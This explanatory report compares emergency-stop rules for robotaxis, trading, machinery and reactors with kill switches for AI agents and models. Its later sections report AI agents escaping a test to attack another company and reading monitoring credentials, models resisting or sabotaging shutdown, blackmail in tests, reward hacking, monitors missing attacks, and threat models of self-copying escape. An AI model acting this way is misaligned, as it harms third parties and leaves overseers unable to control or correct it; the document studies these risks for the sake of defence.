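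On 28 July, Representative Kevin Mullin, a Democrat from the San Francisco area, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would require standard emergency plans, a 24-hour hotline and digital geofencing nationwide. Waymo supports the bill and already does much of what it would require, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). San Francisco's fire chief, Dean Crispen, said that many of the measures were already in place in his city. The bill would therefore have the most effect in states without such rules and on smaller companies that have not yet built these systems.

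| Measure | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California Vehicle Code, section 38751 | Answer officials within 30 seconds; pass on geofencing orders within two minutes | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| California DMV regulations | Reporting, remote staff standards, partial restrictions on fleets | Adopted 28 April 2026, with some parts phased in |
| California Senate Bill 1246 | Local technicians; penalties after 30 minutes | Enacted; applies from 1 July 2028 |
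| Texas authorisation rules | State authorisation and an emergency plan | Due to apply from 28 May 2026 |
| NHTSA demand | Present solutions by the end of July 2026 | No penalties specified |
| Mullin's bill | National hotline, plans and geofencing | Not law |

### Waymo off the freeways

*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the DMV used its power to restrict part of a service, banning Waymo's cars from state freeways after recent incidents and calling them an "imminent hazard". The regulations define this as a condition with a substantial likelihood of causing a severe injury, or making one worse, if the cars keep operating until an investigation is complete, so the DMV can act on a serious suspicion. The clause about worsening an injury would also cover what happened to the woman under the Cruise car.

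A car has fewer safe places to stop on a freeway than on a city street, so a ban limited to freeways is easier to justify than a ban on the whole service. It also avoids stranding passengers across a city, which an immediate shutdown of the fleet could do. As with a suspension in Britain, the regulator can't stop the cars itself and relies on the company, which in this case has to change the routes the cars may take. To get a restriction lifted, a company has to send the department data showing how it has dealt with the fault.

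## Which parts of these rules carry over to AI systems

Most AI systems, unlike robotaxis, have no moving parts to stop. A company typically rents a language model that runs on the supplier's servers. It connects the model to a program that acts on the model's output by sending emails, changing files or paying invoices. The model and the program together form an AI agent. Lawmakers and companies can apply seven features of the older stop rules to such agents. Some also suit a model that serves many customers at once, or a training run, the weeks or months of computing that produce a model.

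AI law contains few binding stop requirements so far. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found such requirements in only seven. Three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation. California may add to them. Governor Newsom announced a panel to advise on a possible "kill switch" for the most advanced models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). The panel has since delivered its recommendations, according to Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

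Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk AI system responsible for its stop button. Perez points out that the Act neither defines the safe state that the stop must lead to nor lets any public authority use the button.

### Tracing an action to its owner

EU trading rules require a firm to know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is behind each order. The equivalent for an AI agent is to have its own account. If an agent logs in with an employee's password, its emails and payments look like the employee's work. With a separate account, each action carries the agent's identifier, which a register can link to a model version and a responsible person.

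Singapore launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. The framework recommends giving each agent a unique identity, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*. Following it is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

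Tracing an agent's actions to the session that produced them is mostly a matter of record-keeping inside one company, but it becomes difficult when the agent acts on somebody else's systems. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), such cases are hard because the victim sees accounts and network traffic, while only the model's supplier can see the session that produced them. The paper proposes a protocol that would let the victim send the supplier a record of the attack and quickly learn which session it came from.

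*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses linking an agent to a person or company whose identity someone has checked. A trading venue can rely on its members to have done this before they send their first order, but a website that any agent can visit has no members to rely on.

### A stop that doesn't need the supplier

The American market access rule keeps order checks under the broker's control, and in its briefing ESMA expects firms to be able to suspend a rented algorithm themselves. A company that rents a model can't switch off the supplier's servers, but it can control what the agent reaches by sending all the agent's actions through a gateway, a server that holds the passwords and forwards or refuses each request. When the company closes the gateway, the model may keep producing text, but the agent can no longer spend money.

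*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) applies the American rule to trading agents by writing credit and price limits in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The agent can't get around such a check with a persuasive argument. But a proof only shows that an order meets the limit as written, so someone still has to choose a sensible limit.

Companies can also buy stops of this kind, such as the one the security firm CrowdStrike sells to corporate security teams (Slashdot, *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?*, 2026). The AI Act gives companies a reason to buy one, because it requires anyone using a high-risk system to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Perez objects that these companies may lack both the information to recognise the risk and the technical means to stop every part of the system. A gateway provides some of those means,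 if the agent cannot bypass it.

### One task or the whole service

ISO 13850 lets designers divide a large installation into sections with their own emergency stops, and EU trading rules require a kill function that can cancel "any or all" orders. An AI service can similarly have separate stops for one task, one agent, one customer or all customers.

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it had no way to cut off only foreign nationals and withdrew both models from everyone.

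The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July that is not law, has the most detailed list of graded stops. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend a single account or "use pattern", and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system or disabling one capability. After a serious incident, the Secretary could order a proportionate stop, and companies that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

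Blocking a pattern of use helps because attackers can open new accounts faster than a company can close them. If 300 accounts all use a model to probe the same kind of bank software, the company can block that activity without affecting other customers.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) starts from the safety instrumented systems of chemical plants and advises officials to look for the least disruptive stop that will end the incident. Officials also need to know who controls that stop and how to reach them. Control is often split, as this selection from Perez shows.

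| What someone stops | Who usually controls it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Access to one tool, such as a payment system | The company using the agent | The program may retry or find another route |
| The program's server | That company or its cloud provider | The program can start again elsewhere |
| The model's answers | The model's supplier | Actions the program has already requested |
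| Electrical power | A utility or data centre | Everything the agent has set in motion elsewhere |

The software company ServiceNow also wants the choice of stop to depend on the business process involved, according to Anthony (2026), *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*. That makes sense for payroll on the last day of the month, but it gives the operator one more thing to consider. ISO dealt with this by having the designer weigh the consequences beforehand, and a company can likewise decide in advance which stop to use for each alarm.

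### Limits that act by themselves

A chemical plant shuts down automatically when pressure passes a set limit, and a broker's controls block orders that are too large. For an AI agent, the limits could apply to money spent per hour, emails sent, files deleted or new permissions requested. A separate program counts these, and the model cannot change the result.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) shows why the limit shouldn't depend on the model. In one academic system of trading agents, a decision took more than four minutes, about as long as S&P 500 futures took to lose 3% in the crash of May 2010. The paper recommends adding a fast path in which simple rules freeze new orders and cancel non-essential pending ones without calling the model. It also advises that an agent should stop trading when it breaches a limit, not sell its position, because many agents selling the same share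 at once would push the price down further.

The paper warns that the data feeding these controls can contain planted instructions. An agent's own report of its spending is therefore a poor basis for a limit, and the bank's record is a better one.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) applies circuit breakers to whole populations of agents. The trigger might be a jump in transactions between agents, and the response could range from slowing a few agents to pausing all non-essential activity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its effect on a market, to give people time to intervene. No single organisation controls all the agents in such a market, so somebody would have to run the breaker for everyone, as exchanges do for shares. The breaker would also be subject to the magnet effect if the agents learned where the threshold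 was.

### Who may restart it

An emergency stop button latches, meaning it stays engaged until someone resets it. In Germany, a driverless vehicle's technical supervisor must find out why the vehicle stopped before releasing it. Software needs such safeguards against restarting at least as much, because companies often set up their servers to restart a crashed program automatically. If someone stops an AI agent by killing its program, it may be running again within seconds.

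The remedy is a stop flag that the agent can't change. The program reads the flag before every action, and only a named person can clear it. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) tested a hard stop, a spending ceiling, a pause that ends when a human approves, and a control that breaks repetitive loops. It recommends keeping the controls' state in a shared database and making them "fail closed", the software version of fail-safe, so that the program stops if it can't read the flag.

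None of the 40 instruments in Perez's survey sets a rule for restarting. Anthropic's models still came back in an orderly way. The company trained a filter to block the demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards, the government validated the fix, and access returned in stages until 1 July. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a similar requirement, under which agents could resume full operation only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

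Perez proposes that a government's emergency order should name who may certify that the conditions for resuming have been met, and that the order should lapse after a short time unless the government renews it with fresh evidence. A lapsing order, the opposite of a latch, protects a company from an official who orders a stop and then loses interest, but at the risk of restarting a dangerous system because somebody missed a deadline. A rule could combine the two by letting the order lapse but keeping the company's own latch in place until its named person has signed.

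Training runs are easier to pause and restart. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so they can stop and resume from an earlier copy. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had rolled back one run that February after finding reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it.

### Testing the stop

Chemical plants test their trips at set intervals, and EU trading firms must test their kill function every year. An agent's owner could do the same by stopping it on a normal working day, measuring the time from the stop command to its last action, and checking that everything works again afterwards. The final check matters because a test can leave a safety device inoperable, as happened with the high-level switch at the Buncefield fuel depot.

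Proposals for AI are weakest on testing before an emergency. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would have officials verify through audits or inspections that a company had carried out an order, but it wouldn't require regular tests beforehand. Feldgoise and colleagues likewise ask how officials will verify a stop once it has happened. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 does require the company's developers to describe how they would roll back a system and how long the rollback would take to reach every user, and a test could check that time.

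Software changes much more often than a shutdown valve, so an annual test is probably too rare. Suppose a company updates its agent every week, and each update has a 1% chance of breaking the stop unnoticed. If nobody tests the stop for a year, it will be broken for about 23% of the year on average. An automatic test after each update would catch most of these faults immediately, and it can run on a copy of the agent connected to simulated suppliers and banks. The annual test on the live system is still worth doing, because the simulation may leave something out.

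### When the service disappears

A reactor still needs cooling after an emergency shutdown, and a trading firm still has positions to manage after using its kill function. Companies that depend on a model likewise need a plan for its shutdown, as *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns. The *AI Kill Switch Act* lists moving customers to a backup or an earlier version among the measures to consider.

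Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to provide a minimum service without AI, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. This is more realistic than requiring normal service. A second model from the same supplier is a doubtful backup, because one order can remove both. Anthropic's customers would have lost access to both in June if they had kept one of the two models in reserve for the other.

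### A purchasing agent orders too much milk

A catering company uses an AI agent to buy food for its 40 canteens. Each canteen needs 60 litres of milk a day, at €1 a litre. One morning the dairy changes its catalogue so that one unit means a 20-litre crate instead of a one-litre carton. The agent still orders 60 units for each canteen, so each order costs €1,200 instead of €60. The company blocks any single order above €2,000, a limit it chose with large events in mind, and caps dairy purchases at €5,000 an hour.

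| Time | What happens | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:09 | The agent places four orders, one every three minutes, for €4,800 in total. | None acts, because each order is below the limit |
| 9:12 | A fifth order would bring the total to €6,000. The gateway refuses it and freezes dairy purchases. | Automatic limit |
| 9:13 | The agent tries to send the order by email. The gateway blocks that too, because a test in the spring had revealed this way round it. | Regular tests |
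| 9:15 | The duty manager sees from the log which agent placed the four orders, which catalogue entry it used and who is responsible for it. | Attribution |
| 9:20 | She finds that the agent for the company's cafés uses the same catalogue and stops its dairy orders as well. Vegetables and bread continue. | Graded scope |
| 9:21 | She withdraws both agents' passwords for the dairy's website. She doesn't need to call the model's supplier. | Stop without the supplier's consent |
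| 9:40 | A clerk orders milk for the other 36 canteens by telephone, from last week's list. | Continuity plan |
| 10:00 | A new hour begins and the spending count returns to zero, but the freeze holds. | Latching |
| 14:00 | The head of purchasing has corrected the catalogue entry and rerun the morning's orders on a test copy. He authorises the restart. | Named person |

Without these safeguards, the agent would have ordered 48,000 litres by 11:00. With the hourly cap but no latch, it would have placed four more wrong orders after 10:00, and four more every hour until someone noticed. A tighter limit that blocked any order more than ten times the canteen's usual amount would have worked better than all the other measures, because it would have stopped the first wrong order. The company would then have had to approve some genuine large orders by hand.

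The stop leaves four orders in place, totalling 4,800 litres, when the canteens needed 240. The clerk rings the dairy, which reduces three of the orders, but a lorry has already left with the first. One canteen receives 1,200 litres and has room for perhaps 200. The agent had paid for that order when it placed it, so the accounts department has to ask for a refund and may not get one. It had also told four canteen managers by email to clear their fridges. Another program read the inflated stock figures and put rice pudding on the menu for the rest of the week.

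As Perez points out, a stop can't undo messages, payments, orders or changed records, wherever it sits in the system. The company therefore needs a list of everything the agent did since the fault began, and someone has to work through it. The log that identified the agent at 9:15 supplies that list, so recording which agent took each action is as useful for the repair as for the stop. Some companies could also have agents place orders that become binding only after, say, 15 minutes. None of the four orders would then have been binding when the gateway froze purchases at 9:12.

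### The charge of false assurance

Authors who draw on functional safety, the engineering discipline behind safety integrity levels (SILs), generally want a separate device to monitor the AI. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that checks an AI component's output against formally specified limits. If the output breaks them, the monitor triggers the safe state, even when the component reports no fault. The paper argues that such a monitor could support a safety case under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars. The approach suits quantities whose limits engineers can specify in advance, such as a car's distance from the vehicle ahead. It would be much less useful against an agent that writes a polite, well-formed email containing a trade secret.

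*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey that starts from financial rules, similarly recommends explicit risk budgets, independent monitoring and records that investigators can use afterwards. The advantage of these measures is that regulators and trading firms have used them for years, and some of their failures are known.

Others think borrowing the emergency stop for AI may reassure people more than it protects them. Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, argues instead for containment, meaning limits on what a system can reach. This is largely consistent with machinery law, which treats the emergency stop as a backup to guards. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) keeps that ranking for walking robots. A company that installs a stop button but gives its agent access to every account has adopted the backup without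 the main protection.

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it is still unclear who would trigger an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. Perez similarly thinks the phrase makes a question of authority and evidence look like an engineering problem. These questions are easy in the milk example because one company owns the agent, bears the loss and can decide for itself. None of this would be true of an order against a model with hundreds of millions of users.

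Cutting the electricity may be the least dependable way to stop an AI system, though many people imagine it as the last resort. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do it at short notice. Officials would first have to find the right building. Engineers also design data centres to keep running when the power fails, unlike conveyors, whose brakes engage. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

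These objections apply more to relying on a button than to the seven features. Perez also studied 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible but absent, the missing element was usually the legal authority to use one, but for agents and physical harm it was usually the technical ability. This split is only a rough guide, because two language models did most of the classifying and their judgements of a system's autonomy were among the least reliable. It still suggests that a duty to build and maintain a working stop would fill a gap for agents, even before anyone settles who may order its use.

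## Where the comparison with AI systems fails

The older stop rules rely on five conditions: there is a known safe state, someone can measure the danger, there is one place to act, the machine can't interfere with its own stop, and emergencies are common enough to show how often the stop fails. AI systems don't fully meet any of these. Some of the gaps exist in the systems companies run today, while others would matter only if more capable systems worked against the people in charge of them.

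### No obvious safe state

After a US government order in June 2026, two widely used Anthropic models were off for everyone within hours. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the effect a global kill switch.

This worked well as a stop, but much of the harm fell on customers. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of hospitals and companies doing vital research had lost access, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The government was worried that the models would help people carry out cyberattacks, but CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, concluded that the stop had hurt the people defending against them. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the controls lasted until 30 June, although the government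 let some vetted users back on 26 June.

Anthropic's older models stayed on throughout, so many customers probably had something to fall back on. For a model, the safe state may be the previous version. A reactor has no simple safe state because of its decay heat, so engineers provided cooling. But a nuclear operator owns the pumps it relies on, while a model's supplier doesn't run the hospital's backup and may not know that the hospital needs one.

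Dependence also makes people less willing to order a stop. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that officials are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know the damage will be manageable, which is a reason to pay for backups in advance. He also describes a "slow capture", in which organisations come to depend on AI over several years while their staff forget how to work without it. This can happen even if the AI works as intended. If nobody at a hospital remembers the paper procedure, for example, the hospital no longer has a safe state to return to when its AI is shut down.

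Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also leave the work in a bad state. Suppose an agent is moving 100,000 patient records to a new database and deletes each old record once it has copied it. If someone cuts it off after 60,000, neither database is complete. Letting it finish the current batch and tidy up would be like a category 1 stop, in which a machine brakes under power before the power goes off. Both rely on a controller that may be at fault. It is better to keep all the old records until someone has checked the new ones, so that the agent can stop at any point. Designers can often create a safe state in this way, but they have to do it for each kind of task.

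Agents may also need an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while looking for answers to a hacking test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI now rewards agents in training for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. This should prevent some emergencies, but agents still need an external stop in case the training fails.

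### Reading the danger

A pressure gauge gives a number that can be compared with a limit the engineer has already chosen, but there is no such gauge for deception. Misuse can also be too slow to exceed any limit on volume, as when a fraudster uses a model to write three convincing letters a day.

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill before the US Congress, shows the difficulty. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* lists the events that companies would have to report. Two of them, ten or more deaths and $100 million in damage, are easy to measure but occur only after the harm is done. A chemical plant's trip would be useless if it acted that late. Other events come earlier but are harder to recognise, such as a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring. The reporting duty also covers only events outside "structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and did its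 damage outside, so a company could dispute whether it counted.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A year later, OpenAI had warnings but no rule that required it to stop a test in response. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the company's network. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two weeks later, the agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

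The best reply is that an operator doesn't have to measure intentions, because actions leave traces and some are unacceptable whatever the intent. OpenAI had not given many of these agents internet access, but one of them reached the internet anyway on 26 May, and an internal team noticed such cases at about that time. A rule to stop the run at any unauthorised connection would have triggered 46 days before the first code ran at Hugging Face.

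The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies this idea more widely, with a list of observable signs and five warning levels. The lowest level means no signs, and the next covers signs seen only in research. The scale helps people decide how worried to be, but level 2 includes "multiple research findings converging on the same indicator". Establishing that takes months of work and judgement, so the scale can't trigger a shutdown.

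OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, in which one AI system reads the reasoning that another writes out as it works, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The company had improved its monitor with hindsight, so this is better evidence that the monitor would catch a repeat of the same incident than that it would catch a new one.

### Copies in many places

A press stands in one place. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, copying it takes

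1,000 × 8 / 10 = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes.

Developers who publish their models' weights can't recall the copies that people have downloaded, so a shutdown order to a developer would stop only the service it runs itself. This limit applies today, even if no model misbehaves. Somani and colleagues point out that people can use and modify open models with little oversight.

Copies that no supplier can switch off have advantages too. During the July attack, Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese model running on its own servers, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). An order like the one in June could not have taken that model away mid-attack.

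The comparison with older kill switches works better for models whose weights stay with the developer. The largest models need data centres, which are hard to hide, and customers reach them only through the company's servers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down a system as relatively straightforward if it is confined to data centres, and much harder if it has spread to personal computers. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, makes the same distinction in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*. He considers a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" and a global one almost impossible.

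But the argument from data centres is stronger for training a model than for running it. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could run a copy are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train the model. Some are abroad, where an American order has no force. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that if an agent escapes without its operator noticing, officials may need to use several stops controlled by different companies at the same time.

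One proposal would build the stop into the chips, where it would work like the dead-man's handle. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggests in Hall's article that each data centre chip could require a message every minute and stop working if none came. The Center for New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar licence for chips in 2024, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). It said existing versions would need hardening against tampering and that the countries with access to the chips would have to cooperate.

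Such a chip would let officials act from one place even if the weights had spread, though only on machines that had the chip. It would also create the risk of a large common-cause failure. If a fault interrupted the sender's signal for more than a minute, every AI service on those chips would stop, including the backups.

### A stop that the agent can reach

Unlike a machine press, a language model can read about its own shutdown, and if it has tools it may be able to interfere with it. Several groups have tested what models do in this situation.

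Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of tasks in a setting where a script would shut them down before they finished, and some models interfered with the script. Researchers at Google DeepMind examined one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the same setting. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, attributes the model's behaviour to a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be the main task. The resistance disappeared when they changed the prompt to say that allowing shutdown took priority. A later replication published by BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, got the same result with OpenAI's o4-mini, but cautions that this doesn't rule out resistance returning.

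In Palisade's own tests, stronger instructions reduced the interference for most models but didn't eliminate it. So researchers still disagree about how much of the behaviour comes from confusion over instructions, and the answer may differ between models.

In 2026, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave seven models orders that would shut down another AI system, and found that models sometimes defied them. Toback, in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, describes one scenario, in which a fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. Fortune (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team had found that scheming for self-preservation almost vanished when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal, and that companies' real prompts rarely do. But Dawn Song, one of the Berkeley researchers, told the magazine that her team's prompts didn't stress it either.

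*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) is the newest and broadest test. It put 15 models through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as accepting shutdown or handing its work to a replacement. It scored both the conversation and the log of the agent's tool use.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Episodes with self-preservation | 26.4% |
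| Lowest rate (Gemini 4 Argon) | 4% |
| Highest rate (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 64% |
| Rate when the agent had to give up access or computing power | 69% |
| Share of self-preservation cases in which the intended outcome did not happen | 70% |
| Share of self-preservation cases that looked like compliance in the conversation | 43% |

The headline rate of about a quarter covers more than sabotage. Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation by behaviour and make no claim about intent. Their definition includes arguing openly and handing a decision back to the person who delegated it, which many managers would welcome. The more worrying figure is the roughly 18% of all episodes in which agents blocked the intended outcome. They did so in 24% of episodes when threatened with deletion and 12% when threatened with a restriction. Google models had both the lowest and highest rates, and the newer of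 the two had the lowest, so the problem doesn't simply grow with each generation.

An engineer would first object to the set-up, because in many of these scenarios the agent had to carry out its own shutdown, and in Palisade's experiment it could access the shutdown script. Machinery law wouldn't accept an emergency stop that depended on the machine's cooperation. Whether the cause is confusion or something more like self-preservation, the remedy is to put the stop where the agent can't access it, and to check the log instead of relying on the agent's report that it has stopped.

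It is hard to keep a stop out of an AI agent's reach. Axios reports that in July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the company's own network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to complete hacking tests. An agent can therefore get into the systems meant to monitor it without trying to avoid shutdown, simply because it collects whatever access it finds. This is a limit of present systems, and it resembles the Triton attack, in which malware reached a chemical plant's safety controllers through the office network.

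Human attackers could also gain control of a remote stop. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that mandatory kill switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The risk is real for a switch that can turn off a whole service remotely, but much smaller for a cable that somebody has to unplug by hand.

### Too few emergencies to count

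Engineers use years of test data from thousands of valves to calculate how often a shutdown valve will fail. There have been only a few AI emergencies, and the systems involved were out of date within months.

A simple calculation shows how little a few successes prove. If a stop works in all of n independent emergencies, its probability of failure could still be as high as

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95% confidence. After three successes, p is 63%. It takes 29 successes in a row to get below 10%, the upper limit for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, and about 300 to get below 1%.

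Simulated attacks are the obvious substitute. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 attacks, running each one ten times. The monitor never caught 20 of them, caught 8 every time and caught the other 12 on some runs. It therefore missed an average of between 53% and 77% of the attacks per run. The attacks were designed to be difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary use may be lower, but it would have to be far lower to meet SIL 1.

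Half the attacks got past the monitor in all ten runs because it had the same blind spots every time. If it had missed each attack half the time at random, only about one in 1,000 would have got past all ten. Running more copies of it would be like adding identical sensors to a tank where sludge can block them all. A different kind of monitor, or a limit on what the agent can reach, would probably help more.

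Test results for an AI model may also fail to carry over to real use, whereas a valve behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. In an earlier experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs where its output described the scenario as genuine, but in only 6.5% of runs where it described the scenario as a test. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that unrealistic tests can make a model look safer than it is.

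Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies and found none whose results could be relied on to hold outside the laboratory. They think responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically, for example by releasing a system onto the internet to see whether anyone can regain control of it.

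Nuclear regulators have a similar problem, because reactor trip systems are needed too rarely to measure how often they fail. Regulators instead estimate the failure rate from data on the system's parts. AI companies could do the same, since they suspend accounts, cancel tasks and restart servers every day. Records of this work could show how long each step takes and how often it fails. They wouldn't cover causes of failure that nobody had thought of, or an opponent who targets the weakest part. For now, many companies and governments lack even the basic figures. The Future Society (2026), reporting on an international meeting in Athens, warned that the capacity to respond to AI incidents "exists on paper only".

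### Half an hour to decide

Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. Since the July attack, OpenAI has required staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule rightly favours stopping when staff are in doubt, but 30 minutes is a long time for software. Knight Capital's faulty router did enough damage in 45 minutes to ruin the firm's year. During the July attack, one agent hesitated over whether it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

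Even so, the problem in July was late detection rather than slow reaction. The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, but the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came on 19 July. Half an hour matters little compared with those eight days, so for today's systems, earlier detection would save more time than faster decisions.

An automatic stop removes the delay, and OpenAI says it wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. This makes sense for a test run, where a false alarm only wastes some computing time. Gruetzemacher advises against automatic shutdown in most cases for power grids and other critical infrastructure, where a false alarm could itself cause a disaster. So a stop can safely act within a second only if it shuts down very little.

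The company running an AI system may also not want to stop it. Vermeer told Hall that companies have an incentive not to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because stopping costs money and helps competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the government had asked Anthropic to block a way round one model's safeguards or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find, and that recalling models on such grounds would stop nearly all new releases. Rozenshtein considers the facts unclear. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging a risk to others while facing a large loss of its own.

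After July, however, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run, at what it called significant cost. But it did this after a public attack on another company. In June, its staff had let the test continue.

Refinery operators, like AI companies, are reluctant to shut down because they lose money when they stop. Their plants stop automatically when a sensor reading passes a preset limit. AI companies could do the same for their own tests and agents. An automatic stop is much harder to set up for a model that hundreds of millions of people use, because no one has agreed what the limit should be.

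### If a system worked against its operators

Most of these difficulties come from accidents, unclear instructions and ordinary commercial pressure. A system that deliberately avoided control would be a different problem, and Gruetzemacher treats it separately. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers like those in markets and reactors, which act automatically and reset quickly. Against an adversary, he recommends increasingly severe measures, each kept in place until people have verified that the danger is over. A quick reset would be a mistake there, because a surviving copy could start again once the restrictions ended.

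Functional safety calculations would also be unreliable. Colgan and colleagues list four reasons why the ordinary stops might all fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has taken over the monitoring, or people can't agree quickly enough that there is an emergency. An engineer would multiply the four probabilities and get a small number. But a capable system could cause all four failures by deceiving or persuading the people involved, so they wouldn't be independent. Traders also react to a stop in advance when they rush to sell before a market halt, but they aren't trying to disable it.

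It is still unclear how likely such a system is. Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible", which rates the quality of the evidence rather than the probability. They found two studies on whether models can copy themselves and keep running, and the results conflict. Their review covers models released up to mid-2025, and they warn that it sets no limit on what later models can do.

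Nobody has a tested way to shut down a capable AI system that has copied itself elsewhere, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) listed this as a question for future research. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power probably won't work if an agent can install itself on other computers faster than officials can find it and issue an order. Gruetzemacher proposes preparing defences that don't depend on outwitting the system, such as physical shutdown controls at power stations and hardware that executes only commands with a valid cryptographic signature. Even a very intelligent system can't forge a sound signature by reasoning alone, though it might persuade somebody to sign a command.
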